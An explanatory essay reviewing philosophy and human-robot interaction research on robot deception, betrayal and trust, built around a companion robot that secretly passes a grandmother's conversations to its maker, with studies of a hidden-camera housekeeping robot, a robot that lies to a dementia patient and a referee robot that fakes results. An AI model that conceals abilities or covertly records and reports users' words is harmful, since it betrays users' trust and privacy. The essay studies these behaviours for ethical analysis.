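# Discovered robot deception: betrayal, loss of trust and whether users leave

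## What counts as deception by a robot, and what users can do when they find out

Robot deception occurs when a robot's words, gestures or appearance give people a false impression. Suppose a family buys a robot for a grandmother who lives alone. It tidies the kitchen, reminds her to take her tablets and chats with her over breakfast. A year later, her daughter learns that the robot has been sending the breakfast conversations to its maker, which uses them to choose advertisements. The grandmother thought the robot was there only to help her, but it was also collecting data for its maker.

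Researchers would call the daughter's finding the discovery, the point at which a user learns of the deception. Discovery can also come from the robot's own behaviour or from an admission. The grandmother might now be outraged, feel betrayed, stop trusting the robot and send it back. These are four separate predictions, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

### A definition without intentions

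In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher defines robot deception by three conditions. First, the robot uses a signal (speech, behaviour or appearance). Second, this use breaks the expectations people normally attach to such signals, most often because the signal is false or misleading. Third, it serves some further end of the robot or a third party. The breakfast robot meets all three conditions: its friendly talk is the signal, people do not expect a companion's friendly talk to be a way of collecting data, and the end is the maker's advertising.

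Philosophers usually define deception as requiring an intent to deceive. Danaher drops that requirement because whether robots have intentions and beliefs at all is one of the things they allegedly mislead people about. He instead draws on Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who argued in 2017 that every conversation has standing norms and that a speaker deceives by breaking them for an ulterior purpose. On that account, a speaker can deceive even by telling the truth, for instance by bringing up an irrelevant fact to distract somebody. Danaher extends the account from speech to gestures and looks, because much of what disturbs critics of social robots involves eyes and faces.

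The condition about a further end separates deception from error. A robot that misreports the temperature because of a faulty sensor breaks an expectation, but to no further end, so it is only in error. The condition also raises the problem of whose end it is. Danaher accepts that a robot can be said to have a goal, since even a simple algorithm works towards some output, but expects that the goal will often trace back to a designer or manufacturer. Danaher therefore asks whose motives the robot's signals really serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters.

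*Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI), holds that a robot cannot technically deceive. It treats the robot as an instrument and its developers as responsible. Whether the deceiver is the robot or its developers makes little difference to how cases are classified, because Danaher's definition already allows for deception that serves a third party's ends. It matters more when a user looks for someone to blame.

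### Where a concealed aim or skill belongs

Danaher sorts robot deception into three types by what the robot misleads people about. In external state deception, it misleads them about something outside itself, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, it suggests an ability or inner state that it lacks, as when it turns its eyes towards a visitor though it cannot see. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has. The standard example is a robot that looks away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

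Concealing a skill, such as recording sound or moving fast, is plainly hidden state deception. An ulterior objective counts only when the robot's signals conceal the objective itself. Having one is not enough, because every robot deception serves some ulterior end; the diagnostic robot, for example, also has a sales motive. Danaher counts intentions among the things an agent can mislead others about, and Esposito and colleagues, restating the category, include a robot's programming and its operational motives. The breakfast robot hides both a skill (it transmits speech) and an objective (it gathers material for advertising). If it also recommended a brand of tea on false grounds, that would be external state deception as well.

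It is harder to decide whether silence counts as deception. The definition requires a signal, and a vacuum cleaner that maps the flat and uploads the map may never say or do anything false. Danaher counts physical appearance as a signal, so perhaps looking like a plain vacuum cleaner is enough. But that reading is so broad that it risks making every connected appliance with an unread privacy policy a deceiver. Silence is easier for Esposito and colleagues to classify, because they use an older distinction between showing the false and hiding the truth, and count omission as hiding the truth.

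Scholars also disagree about the border between superficial and hidden states. Danaher thinks that most superficial state deception is not deception, because a robot's outward behaviour, if consistent, is the best evidence anyone can have of what it feels or can do. Henrik Skaug Sætra, another writer on the ethics of social robots, objects that people infer hidden states from superficial ones, so the two are closely connected. Esposito and colleagues side with Sætra and merge the two categories. This is a drawback for anyone interested in concealment, because a robot that fakes cheerfulness and a robot that hides its speed end up under the same heading.

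### Two kinds of trust

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychologists most often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The grandmother is vulnerable because the robot may get her tablets wrong and may pass on what she says. Relying on it for her tablets requires performance trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and competent. When she talks to it, she also needs moral trust, the belief that it is honest, open and well-meaning. Her daughter's discovery is not evidence about whether the robot gets the tablets right.

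Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trust needs a partner capable of good will. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat machines as things they can trust, whether or not this is a mistake. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), around the distinction. The 16 items of the first version, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), include "predictable", "consistent" and "skilled" for performance trust, and "sincere", "candid" and "principled" for moral trust. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle tried the measure on 798 people, using scenarios in which a robot's behaviour improved or worsened.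 Ratings changed on all four qualities they started with (reliable, capable, ethical, sincere), but the overall pattern best fitted two broader kinds of trust, one combining reliable and capable and the other combining ethical and sincere.

A second version adds benevolence, which roughly means that the robot is kind and looks out for others. It has less published support. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust – version 2* (2024) gives it 23 per cent on a checklist for sound scale-building, but notes that much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation.

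### Four reactions that can come apart

Disapproval is a negative judgment of the conduct. Researchers measure it with a rating or by asking directly whether the deception was acceptable. People who notice a deception do not necessarily disapprove of it. In one experiment reviewed by Esposito and colleagues, Katie Winkle and colleagues had an exercise robot claim to have feelings or preferences it did not have. Most participants answered either that the robot was not deceptive or that it was, but acceptably so.

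People can also disapprove of deception on someone else's behalf. Participants in a vignette study judge a written story, so they can condemn a robot's deception even though no robot has deceived them. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), for example, includes a case in which a housekeeping robot films a guest.

Felt betrayal is more personal, in that a user reports being let down by something they thought was on their side. This feeling can be measured whether or not a robot can really betray anyone. *AI-washing* (2025) took its measure of betrayal from earlier research on wronged customers. The study concerned a fictitious health insurer whose claims about using AI did not always match its practice. Respondents rated statements such as "I felt cheated", "I felt betrayed" and "I felt lied to", and separately rated how likely they were to renew the policy. Two further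 statements, that the company intended to take advantage and that it tried to abuse the respondent, are about the company's motives, so a high score may reflect accusation as well as hurt.

People may not feel betrayed even when the facts look like a betrayal. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reports reactions to a "betrayal" scenario close to the grandmother's story, in which an AI suddenly reveals, after many years, that it uses a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen respondents (54 per cent) had mixed feelings, six thought it bad and six thought it good. Five said the user should have known better. Nobody described it as a failure of loyalty in the sense of a breach between members of one group. However, the respondents were imagining the scenario and had not lived with such an AI for years.

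Leaving means ending use, whether by returning the robot, unplugging it, deleting the account or cancelling the subscription. Researchers often measure only what people say they intend to do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with flattering chatbots, measured moral trust and performance trust with the MDMT, and measured return with a single seven-point question about using the model again. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues ran an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its human partner down. Moral violations reduced moral trust and willingness to collaborate in future more than performance failures did, but that willingness is also only an intention. Everett and colleagues give reason for caution about self-reports, since people often report trusting a system that they do not use, and some call AI untrustworthy and then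 follow its advice.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm in a Canadian laboratory that copied the street vendors who offer a customer a cone and then pull it away. Ninety participants each reached for a cone-shaped object in two handovers, one direct and one with a run of five tricks that nobody had warned them about. Some never got hold of the cone in the handover with the tricks. After the tricks, participants rated the robot lower on reliability and on all three moral scales (ethics, transparency, benevolence). They also enjoyed themselves more and rated the robot slightly more competent, even though competence and reliability are both part of performance trust.

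The amount participants would pay for an ice cream from the robot did not change overall. Among those who got the longest version of the joke, it rose from $4.59 to $9.87, though Kim and colleagues warn that the answers varied widely. The joke ended with the robot offering the cone, so it was much milder than covert recording, but trust scores alone would still have been a poor guide to what people would pay.

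### Who is in a position to leave

An owner can return a robot, switch it off or stop paying for it. An owner who does so may lose useful help and a robot they are fond of, and returning it does not retrieve the recordings. The grandmother may not have these options because her daughter bought the robot, and the two women may react quite differently.

Other people have less say over whether a robot stays. A guest can leave a house but cannot make the host get rid of the robot. A patient depends on a hospital that chose the machine, and an employee who refuses to work beside one may risk losing their job. If they distrust the robot, they can cover its camera, lower their voices, ask for a human, or put up with it. Danaher argues that a companion robot's relationship is with the end user, who shares experiences with it, and treats the manufacturer as an outsider. The person with the most reason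 to feel betrayed may thus have the least power to remove the robot. If that person could not have left, their continued contact with the robot is weak evidence that they have forgiven it.

Laboratory volunteers did not buy the robot, and the experimenter decides when the session ends. They can report lower trust, but they have hardly any relationship with the robot to break off.

### Sixteen experiments

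That is a problem for the evidence Esposito and colleagues collected. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for work on robots and deception, with the last searches in January and March 2024. They kept 16 of the 439 records they found, all studies published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants in total. One study had 1,565 of those participants, and the smallest had 14. Outcomes differed so much between studies that the reviewers did not try to pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

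The reviewers included only experiments that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive and measured its effects on the people deceived. Research on a home robot that leaked video would not have qualified if it had been written up as a privacy study. The reviewers also note that researchers have seldom studied concealment. Only one of the sixteen studies, a 2010 experiment by Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito with 20 participants, had a robot hide a physical ability.

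These studies measure trust more often than any other outcome, using measures that range from the MDMT to the number of tokens people give a robot in an economic game. Other outcomes in the reviewers' tables include engagement, attachment, blame and speeding in a driving simulator. The tables include no measure of felt betrayal or of whether anyone stopped using a robot. The closest item to betrayal is Terada and Ito's question about feeling outwitted.

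The closest example is in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (Vazquez, May and colleagues, 2011). A robot refereed a game among students and secretly evened out the wins by making false announcements about who had won. This small-scale hidden objective was meant to keep them playing longer. The researchers asked players whether they would play again, both before and after telling them the truth. Esposito and colleagues report that learning of the lie did not lower the wish to play. Vazquez and colleagues say that some players liked the balancing once they knew about it, while others lost interest, mostly because they thought it was unfair. These accounts can both be true, because the average wish to play can stay the same when some players become more interested and others less.

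Esposito and colleagues conclude that users were less likely to accept further interactions with the robot once trust was damaged, but their results do not support so broad a claim. They may be referring to a memory card game in which bad tips from a robot were associated with less willingness to take its later tips, but a user who ignores a tip may still be willing to interact with the robot. In their own discussion section, they report that people who learned of a deception were no less willing to continue.

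## A robot that looks away while it films: can a machine betray?

*Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), an essay by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues on the privacy harms of home robots, describes a robot that looks away from its user while a concealed camera keeps recording. One of the five design principles the essay proposes is honest anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism means seeing human qualities in things that are not human, and designers encourage it with faces, voices and gestures. The robot breaks the principle because its user relaxes when it looks away, thinking, as she would with a person, that it is not watching her.

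Leong and Selinger (2019) call breaking the principle "dishonest anthropomorphism". In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, they classify the ways it can happen and the harms that can follow. According to Danaher, they reason that people respond automatically to humanlike features and expect a thing with eyes to see roughly what a person would see. A robot may also see in infrared, and people who don't suspect this have no reason to protect themselves.

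Sherry Turkle, a long-standing critic of social robots, holds that a robot that laughs or shows concern tricks people into believing in a mutual relationship. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reply that emotional signals exist to help two parties coordinate, and that a signal is true or false according to how well it does this, whether or not a feeling lies behind it. On their view, a robot's smile can be honest. But looking away while filming is deceptive on either view, because the gesture conceals an ulterior motive.

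It is less clear how bad the deception is. Companies already collect data through phones and websites, and Danaher asks why doing so through a robot should be especially wrong. He answers that the robot betrays its user.

### The argument for betrayal

Isaac and Bridewell, whose account of deception Danaher extends, hold that a robot may deceive people when this serves a greater good. By that rule, secretly filming people for marketing would be wrong, while filming them to predict a terrorist attack might be permissible, subject to the usual objections to surveillance. Danaher thinks social robots need a stricter rule. His argument can be set out in four steps:

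1. Close relationships carry duties of loyalty.
2. Makers sell some robots as friends, companions or carers, and some of these robots do come to have close relationships with their users.
3. A robot that hides an ability, against its user's interests, undoes such a relationship.
4. To undo a close relationship in this way is to betray the other party. The robot therefore betrays its user.

The idea of a close relationship comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thick" from "thin" relations in the book *On Betrayal* (2017). Margalit gives typical cases and no exact definition. Buying something is a typical thin relation. It has a limited purpose, it ends when both sides have fulfilled the contract, and they owe each other little else. Family and friendship are the typical thick relations. They have no set purpose or end date, and what holds them together, which Margalit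 calls glue, is a sense of belonging, a shared history and a shared meaning. People in a thick relation have to protect one another's interests and be able to trust one another not to work against them.

Margalit describes betrayal as the ungluing of a thick relation. Anything can count as betrayal if it gives a person good reason to reassess what the relationship meant. Betrayal typically involves a third party. A husband who has an affair betrays his wife with someone else, and an informer betrays friends to the police. In the robot's case, the third party is whoever receives the recordings.

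Danaher compares a robot's user to Roxane in *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Cyrano loves Roxane but writes to her on behalf of the better-looking Christian. She falls in love with the writer of the letters, believing he is Christian, and learns the truth too late. A robot's user likewise hears its words but may not know whose purposes they serve, or whether those purposes are benign or malicious. Unlike Cyrano, who loved Roxane, the maker of the breakfast robot wanted to choose advertisements.

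The third party could also be another user, since Danaher allows that one robot can owe loyalty to several users and that these duties can conflict. Suppose the grandmother asks her robot not to tell her daughter about the tablets she skipped, and it tells the daughter anyway. The robot would be like a person whose two friends want different things, and the theory would not determine whose wishes should come first.

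If the relation between user and robot is thin, the robot's duties are mostly those in the contract and user agreement, and other considerations can easily outweigh them. If the relation is thick, loyalty is much harder to override. People often stand by a friend who has had an affair or a son who has vandalised something, even when they think it was wrong. In a thick relation, a company could not excuse the hidden camera just by pointing to a clause in the user agreement.

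Danaher limits the argument in two ways. It excludes robots that will only ever have thin relations with people, such as a self-driving car or a machine that makes coffee in a café. And concealment counts as betrayal only when it undermines the relationship, so a companion robot that hid its ability to sing until its owner's birthday would not betray anyone. He even expects loyal robots to deceive outsiders on their users' behalf, as a father might cover for his son.

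### Why a robot's friendliness has to be real enough

If a robot's affection is fake from the start, it is hard to see what relationship the hidden camera could undo. Danaher addresses this with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that a robot's outward behaviour, if consistent and complete, is enough to justify treating its apparent feelings and abilities as real. A user whose robot consistently acts as though it cares about her may treat it as caring about her, without looking for an inner state behind the behaviour.

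The theory is about evidence for feelings. Danaher takes no position on what feelings are, so he does not claim they are only behaviour. He says he knows his love for his partner directly, but she can judge it only by what he does. Everyone has to judge other people's feelings this way, so he sees no reason to require more evidence from robots.

Danaher thinks it is an unjustified attachment to biology to treat a whimpering robot differently from a whimpering dog because only the dog is made of living tissue, if the robot's behaviour is otherwise consistent. He thinks it safer to include too many beings in our moral concern than too few. He answers people who would insist on a brain by citing people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like other adults. Nobody doubts their feelings. He then asks readers to imagine that such a person turned out to have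 no brain tissue at all. This may be impossible, but he thinks anyone who can imagine it will find it difficult to say why the person's feelings should suddenly stop counting.

A user who wants to know whether a robot can see should check whether it can describe her clothes and whether its gaze follows her around the room. Painted eyes fail this test. Similarly, a robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against her interests on others may be a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent.

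Anyone who condemns the hidden camera as a betrayal must first accept that the robot's friendly manner is not itself a deception, which Danaher admits is ironic. Turkle, who thinks that simulated love is never love, can still object to the camera, but only on other grounds, such as privacy.

The requirement of consistency also creates a problem for the argument, because the robot with the hidden camera was acting against its user all along. If she had seen everything it did, including the recording, she would never have been entitled to think of it as a friend, so perhaps there was no thick relation to undo. But the same could be said of a marriage in which the husband had a secret affair for ten years. Nobody would tell his wife that the marriage was never what she thought and so he hadn't betrayed her. She had good reason to believe in the marriage, and that seems to be enough for betrayal.

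Masotti raises a more serious difficulty in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*. Certain displays of emotion reliably indicate that a person is trustworthy, so people have learned to rely on them. They do the same with machines, where these displays can mislead them. A designer can give a robot a guilty look without making it any more likely to behave well. Danaher could answer that users should look at a longer record of behaviour, but when a robot has a concealed ability, users cannot see the part of the record that matters most.

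### Can a robot be party to a thick relation?

Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations, though he does not discuss robots. Danaher supposes this would be because robots lack the necessary capacities, and replies with ethical behaviourism. He also argues that makers design and advertise companion robots for this role, so they should not escape the duties that go with it just because the companion is a machine. Finally, he thinks thick relations are flexible enough to include new members, so a robot that laughs with someone, helps her and shares moments with her for long enough can create the glue of such a relation.

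Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, argues that robots cannot be friends, drawing on the same sociology that defenders of robot friendship have used. Erving Goffman compared everyday social life to acting, and some philosophers, Danaher among them, infer that a robot that performs friendship well enough is a friend. Coggins thinks they have misread Goffman. A gay man who lets his colleagues think he is straight is giving a performance, but when he comes out to a colleague he trusts, the performance stops. People make friends by telling each other true things about their lives that they don't tell everyone. A robot has no experiences and therefore no life story, so anything it confides is fiction.

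Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that even a devoted user cannot be a friend to a chatbot. Being someone's friend, they say, means caring about their good for their own sake, and software has no good of its own because any needs it has depend on other people's purposes. They acknowledge that writers such as Kate Darling compare robots to pets, which people can love without being loved equally in return, but respond that a pet, unlike software, has a life that can go well or badly.

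These arguments are stronger against robot friendship than against robot betrayal. Thick relations include more than friendship. A citizen can betray a country, and a parent can betray a baby too young to be loyal to anyone. Danaher's argument only requires that the robot owe the user something, whereas Lott and Hasselberger mainly show that the user cannot owe the robot friendship. Coggins's argument bears more directly on betrayal, because a shared history is part of what holds thick relations together for Margalit. Danaher would say that the breakfast robot shared a year of breakfasts with its user, while on Coggins's view it was present but had no experiences to share.

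Many robots send what they hear to their manufacturers, and Coggins and Danaher also draw opposite lessons from this. Coggins fears that calling such a machine a friend would make surveillance look acceptable and would imply that human friends, too, may pass on what people tell them in confidence. Danaher calls it a friend to say that it must not pass anything on. Coggins thinks even a robot that sends nothing to anyone can wrong its user, because it draws out confidences that people would normally share only with someone who cared about them, and the user takes that risk for a bond that does not exist.

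Courts could protect users without deciding who is right. The law already imposes duties of loyalty, called fiduciary duties, in some professional relationships, such as those between lawyer and client or trustee and beneficiary. Danaher considers extending these duties to robots or the companies that control them. He has reservations, because the duties now cover only a narrow range of dealings and he does not want to lose the benefits of robot companions. But a fiduciary duty might give the grandmother most of the protection she needs, since a court could order the company to act in her interests without first ruling on whether her robot was her friend.

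### Betrayed, let down or only disappointed

Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, deny that a robot can betray anyone. They rely on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. People are disappointed when something fails to meet their expectations. Betrayal, as Wacquez and colleagues present it, also requires that someone pursue their own interest and intend harm. A robot can disappoint its user, either because it malfunctions or because the user overestimated it, but it has no such intentions.

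Wacquez and colleagues conclude that people may not be trusting robots at all. Trusting someone means giving them the chance to betray you, so if a robot cannot betray, people merely rely on it. They quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who says that when I rely on someone I remain the judge of what they do, whereas when I trust someone I let them be the judge of what I do. Trust also allows people to make demands on each other, and they think it would be absurd to demand that a robot treat you as you deserve.

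Intention to harm is a very strict condition, though. Many people who have affairs badly want not to hurt anyone, but they still betray their partners. Under Margalit's test, what matters is whether the partner has good reason to reassess the relationship, and they may have one whatever the betrayer intended. Baier's own wording also leaves room for a middle case, in which someone lets a person down without betraying them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophical paper on when a breach of trust is a betrayal, quotes Baier's remark that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

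*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses loyalty to distinguish betrayal from being let down. An editor may feel let down if an author promises the journal an article and never writes it, but may feel betrayed if the author writes it and sends it to a rival, because the arrangement depended on the author preferring this journal to others. By the same reasoning, a robot that forgot the grandmother's tablets would only have let her down, while one that passed her breakfast conversations to an advertiser would be more like the author who went to the rival. This supports Danaher's emphasis on loyalty, but the paper also treats loyalty as a commitment that someone has made. A company that advertises a faithful companion can certainly make a commitment, but it is doubtful whether the robot can.

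A user who half expected the recording may still have a complaint. According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a person can act trustingly without feeling trust, as when a climber grabs the hand of a partner he doubts because he has nothing else to hold. Jesus expected Judas to turn on him, but it was still a betrayal because Jesus had kept him among the apostles and was relying on his loyalty. Someone who suspects her robot but has nobody else to talk to could be in a similar position.

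Donati (2025) holds that people's dealings with autonomous systems in general are morally more complicated than reliance on an object, but that the usual accounts of genuine trust do not fit them either. Wacquez and colleagues accept that a robot can break people's unspoken expectations and leave them with a sense of rupture, or lead them to disengage. Their argument can therefore show at most that users who feel betrayed by the robot are mistaken, not that users won't feel betrayed.

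### Who does the betraying

Even if users would be wrong to blame the robot, they might be right to blame the people behind it. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021), Sætra argues that a human is always responsible for what a robot does, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who put it to use. On this view, a robot is like a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade, and designers cannot excuse themselves by calling the machine unpredictable, since they made it that way. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a blog post about an early draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, describes the household robot as a projection of its manufacturer into people's personal space and asks readers to imagine one made by Facebook.

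This view blames the right party but makes the charge of betrayal harder to support. The maker and the user have a contract of sale, which is Margalit's standard example of a thin relation, and a company that breaks it has cheated a customer. If the robot is only a costume, the user has no close companion who could betray them, and the hidden camera is an ordinary, if nasty, case of commercial deception.

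Danaher avoids this result by placing the thick relation between the robot and the user and treating the maker as an outsider. The three parties then fit Margalit's pattern, with the robot betraying the user to the maker. His position is easier to accept if we imagine a human in the robot's place. If a company paid a woman to live with the grandmother, befriend her and report on their conversations, the woman would betray the grandmother, and the company would have arranged it. With a robot instead, the grandmother's experience could be much the same, but only the company could answer for what happened. Danaher seems to hold both views, since he assigns the duty of loyalty to the robot in some passages and to its designers and manufacturers in others. Assigning it to the designers and manufacturers is more practical, because nobody can sue or shame a robot.

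Users may not separate a robot from the people behind it. In *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) add a "deployer" to the usual pair of user and robot. The deployer is whoever the user thinks is responsible for the encounter, such as a researcher running an experiment or a manager who brings a robot into the workplace. Cameron and colleagues suggest that people who judge whether a robot is honest or kind are really judging the deployer, so mistrust of the deployer can show up as mistrust of the robot.

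If so, low ratings of a robot's sincerity may partly reflect what people think of a company. Laboratory studies have the opposite problem. Volunteers generally trust the university to keep them safe and can stop whenever they like, which Cameron and colleagues warn may make trust in the robot artificially high. At home, it may not be obvious who deployed the robot. The grandmother got hers from her daughter, and she may well be angry with her daughter when she learns about the recordings.

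### Faked feelings and hidden cameras

Danaher considers it far worse for a robot to conceal an ability than to display a feeling it lacks. Sætra doubts that the two can be separated, because a robot that displays something it lacks also conceals what it is really like. A robot that fakes empathy conceals that it has none, and one that fakes pain conceals that nothing can hurt it. Sætra's best example is a robot that pauses before it answers, perhaps with a hand on its chin, although it could have answered at once. The pause suggests a mental effort that the robot isn't making and conceals how fast it is.

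Danaher can accept the last example, because he says that a robot may use a genuine outward signal to conceal something else. The thinking pose conceals a real ability, speed, and would count as hidden state deception by his definition. In the empathy example, however, the robot conceals only a lack of empathy. According to ethical behaviourism, nobody has better evidence about whether the robot has empathy than its behaviour, which suggests that it does. So Sætra's objection succeeds only against someone who already rejects ethical behaviourism, as Sætra does by insisting that what matters is the effect on the person deceived.

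Sætra concludes that both kinds of deception may be betrayal. Sætra's bar is lower than Margalit's and requires only that people in the relationship expect the truth. A market trader who names an inflated opening price betrays nobody if haggling is the custom, but the user of a home robot has no such custom to warn her. On this account, a robot could betray someone it had just met. The theory is simpler than Danaher's and avoids the dispute about robot friendship, but it no longer explains why being deceived by a companion should be worse than being deceived by a shop.

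### What users are owed and what they will do

Some evidence suggests that people judge robots by different standards than they judge humans. In 2015, Malle and colleagues asked people about trolley dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People applied moral norms to robots too, but cared more about results and less about rules than when they judged a human. They might therefore excuse a robot for a useful deception that they would condemn in a friend.

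Danaher replies that trolley dilemmas do not involve a companion robot deciding something about its own user, so the findings may not carry over. He adds that even if they did, they would describe the attitudes people have, while his argument concerns the attitudes people ought to have. This second reply means that no survey can refute his argument. Even if people did not mind hidden cameras at all, Danaher could still say that the robot had betrayed them. But it also means that the argument cannot predict how users will react.

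Betrayal in his sense also does not depend on discovery. The breakfast robot broke its duty the first morning it sent a conversation to its maker, whether or not the daughter ever found out. People can feel betrayed, lose trust or leave over it only once they know or at least suspect. Even then, a person with reason to reassess a relationship may keep it. Margalit calls thick relations "the relations we care most about", and many people stay with a spouse who has betrayed them. A user attached to her robot may find it harder to give up than an appliance she never cared about.

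Later writers have credited Danaher, Leong and Selinger with the idea that hidden state deception does irreparable harm to the human-robot relationship. Danaher writes of a unique harm, which is a different claim, and never predicts that users will leave. In their abstract, Leong and Selinger say they identify types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms these can cause, to help engineers and regulators protect consumers. They do not say there that the harms are irreparable or that users will leave. Danaher's summary of their paper mentions surveillance, manipulation and the need for transparency, but no such forecast.

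Sætra predicts that people who trust and are betrayed will be less ready to trust again, because they learn from experience, and fears that they may become warier of other people as well as of robots. Sætra says that further research is needed to find out how far this happens. The loss of trust could also be narrow. Sætra points out that someone who always praises a partner's clothes will lose credibility as a judge of clothes without losing the partner's trust in general. Similarly, a user who learned about the hidden camera might stop undressing in front of the robot but still let it fetch her tablets.

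## The housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a guest

Danaher's argument concerns what a robot owes its user. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, published in 2024, was one of the first experiments on how people react to a robot with a hidden camera. Andres Rosero, a doctoral student in psychology at George Mason University in Virginia, wrote it with four colleagues, including Bertram Malle, who had helped to build the MDMT. They wrote a short story for each of Danaher's three types of deception and asked members of the public to judge the robot in it. They also suggest that people who discover a robot's hidden abilities may consider giving it up, but they did not test this.

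### Alex, Maria and Anita

In the hidden state story, Alex books a house on the outskirts of a city through an app like Airbnb. Alex then reads about a string of robberies in the area but is not allowed to cancel. A robot housekeeper cleans the house daily and shows no sign of being able to do anything else. Only the reader learns, in the last paragraph, that the robot has been recording video while it works, including when Alex was in the house.

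In the external state story, a robot does the chores for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and monitors her mood and vital signs. She asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but Maria cannot remember this, and hearing about it may bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores her, she will probably ask again, and it cannot call her doctor every time. The robot tells her that Steven will be home soon.

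In the superficial state story, researchers put a robot to work in a home goods store to see how the staff adjust to it. It chats with them to form bonds, although it has no feelings. While helping an employee, Anita, carry a large couch, it says that it will be sore tomorrow and complains about the pay. Anita is worried about the robot, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her.

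Unlike the robot that looks away while it films, Alex's robot makes no misleading gesture and says nothing, so any false impression comes from its appearing to be only a housekeeper. Rosero and colleagues still call this dishonest anthropomorphism because they extend the term beyond humanlike bodies to humanlike social roles.

The researchers recruited 507 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and kept the answers of 498. Participants were between 18 and 84 years old and mostly had little experience with robots, rating it 24.5 out of 100 on average. Each read one story, which appeared a paragraph at a time so that nobody could skip to the questions. The session took just under five minutes.

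Participants first rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, on a slider from -100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). They then answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the behaviour was deceptive, and rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100. Finally, they wrote down which behaviour they had in mind, how they would justify what the robot did, and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. Three of the researchers sorted these written answers into themes and discussed each disagreement until they settled it.

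### More deceptive than an outright lie

| Story | Readers | Mean approval (-100 to +100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | "Yes, deceptive" | "No" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex (hidden camera) | 161 | -74.6 | 78.3 | 117 | 12 | 32 |
| Anita (pretended soreness) | 166 | -39.3 | 60.4 | 92 | 36 | 38 |
| Maria (lie about her husband) | 169 | +22.7 | 62.4 | 93 | 38 | 38 |

(The three groups add up to 496, two short of the total that the paper gives.)

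Readers disapproved most of the hidden camera and also thought it the most deceptive. They found the other two robots about equally deceptive, but approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the pretended soreness, and the average approval ratings for these two were 62 points apart. The story people read accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in approval but only 6 per cent of the variation in perceived deceptiveness. So how deceptive people find a robot is a poor guide to how much they mind what it did.

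The ice cream robot is a more extreme case. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, its tricks sharply raised ratings of both deceptiveness and enjoyment, although people felt less safe.

Maria's readers varied widely around the average in their approval of the lie to her. The standard deviation was 59 points, so many must have disapproved, some strongly. Alex's readers were closer to unanimous.

More participants called the robot deceptive when it filmed without saying so than when it told a falsehood, which is odd if "deceptive" simply means causing a false belief. Perhaps people hear the word as an accusation and don't like to apply it to a robot they think did the right thing. The order of the questions may have encouraged this, because participants had to approve or disapprove before they said whether the robot had deceived anyone. Most of those who read about Alex still treated silence as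 deception, at least when a camera was running.

Rosero and colleagues expected more readers to be unsure about Anita's robot than about the others, because philosophers disagree about whether a robot deceives anyone by displaying feelings. But 38 readers were unsure about Anita's robot, the same number as for Maria's, and the difference from the 32 for Alex's was not statistically significant.

### What would excuse the robot

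To understand why people accept some deceptions, Rosero and colleagues borrowed another idea from Isaac and Bridewell, the superseding norm. This is a norm important enough to override a standing norm, such as honesty, in a particular case. For example, someone might flatter a friend who has been depressed about a new haircut, because the friend needs support more than a frank opinion. A justification appeals to a superseding norm, so saying that a robot lied because of its programming explains the lie without justifying it.

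Of the 169 people who read Maria's story, 98 gave a justification for the lie that the researchers had listed in advance from pilot studies. Sixty-four said that the lie prevented harm, and 34 said that it spared her feelings. One participant called lying "the least bad option". Only ten readers said that nothing could justify the lie.

Alex's readers had more trouble justifying the robot's behavior. Of the 161, 38 gave a listed justification. Twenty-three of them mentioned robberies or safety, and 15 thought the video might be for checking the robot's cleaning. Fifty-eight readers said that the filming could not be justified. Of Anita's 166 readers, 45 gave a listed justification, nearly always that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers, and 38 said there was no justification. Forty-six of Anita's readers, 25 of Alex's and 14 of Maria's cited the robot's programming or its inability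 to deceive.

(Counts are safer than percentages here. The 15 people who mentioned cleaning are 39 per cent of the 38 who gave a justification, but the paper puts them at 28.6 per cent.)

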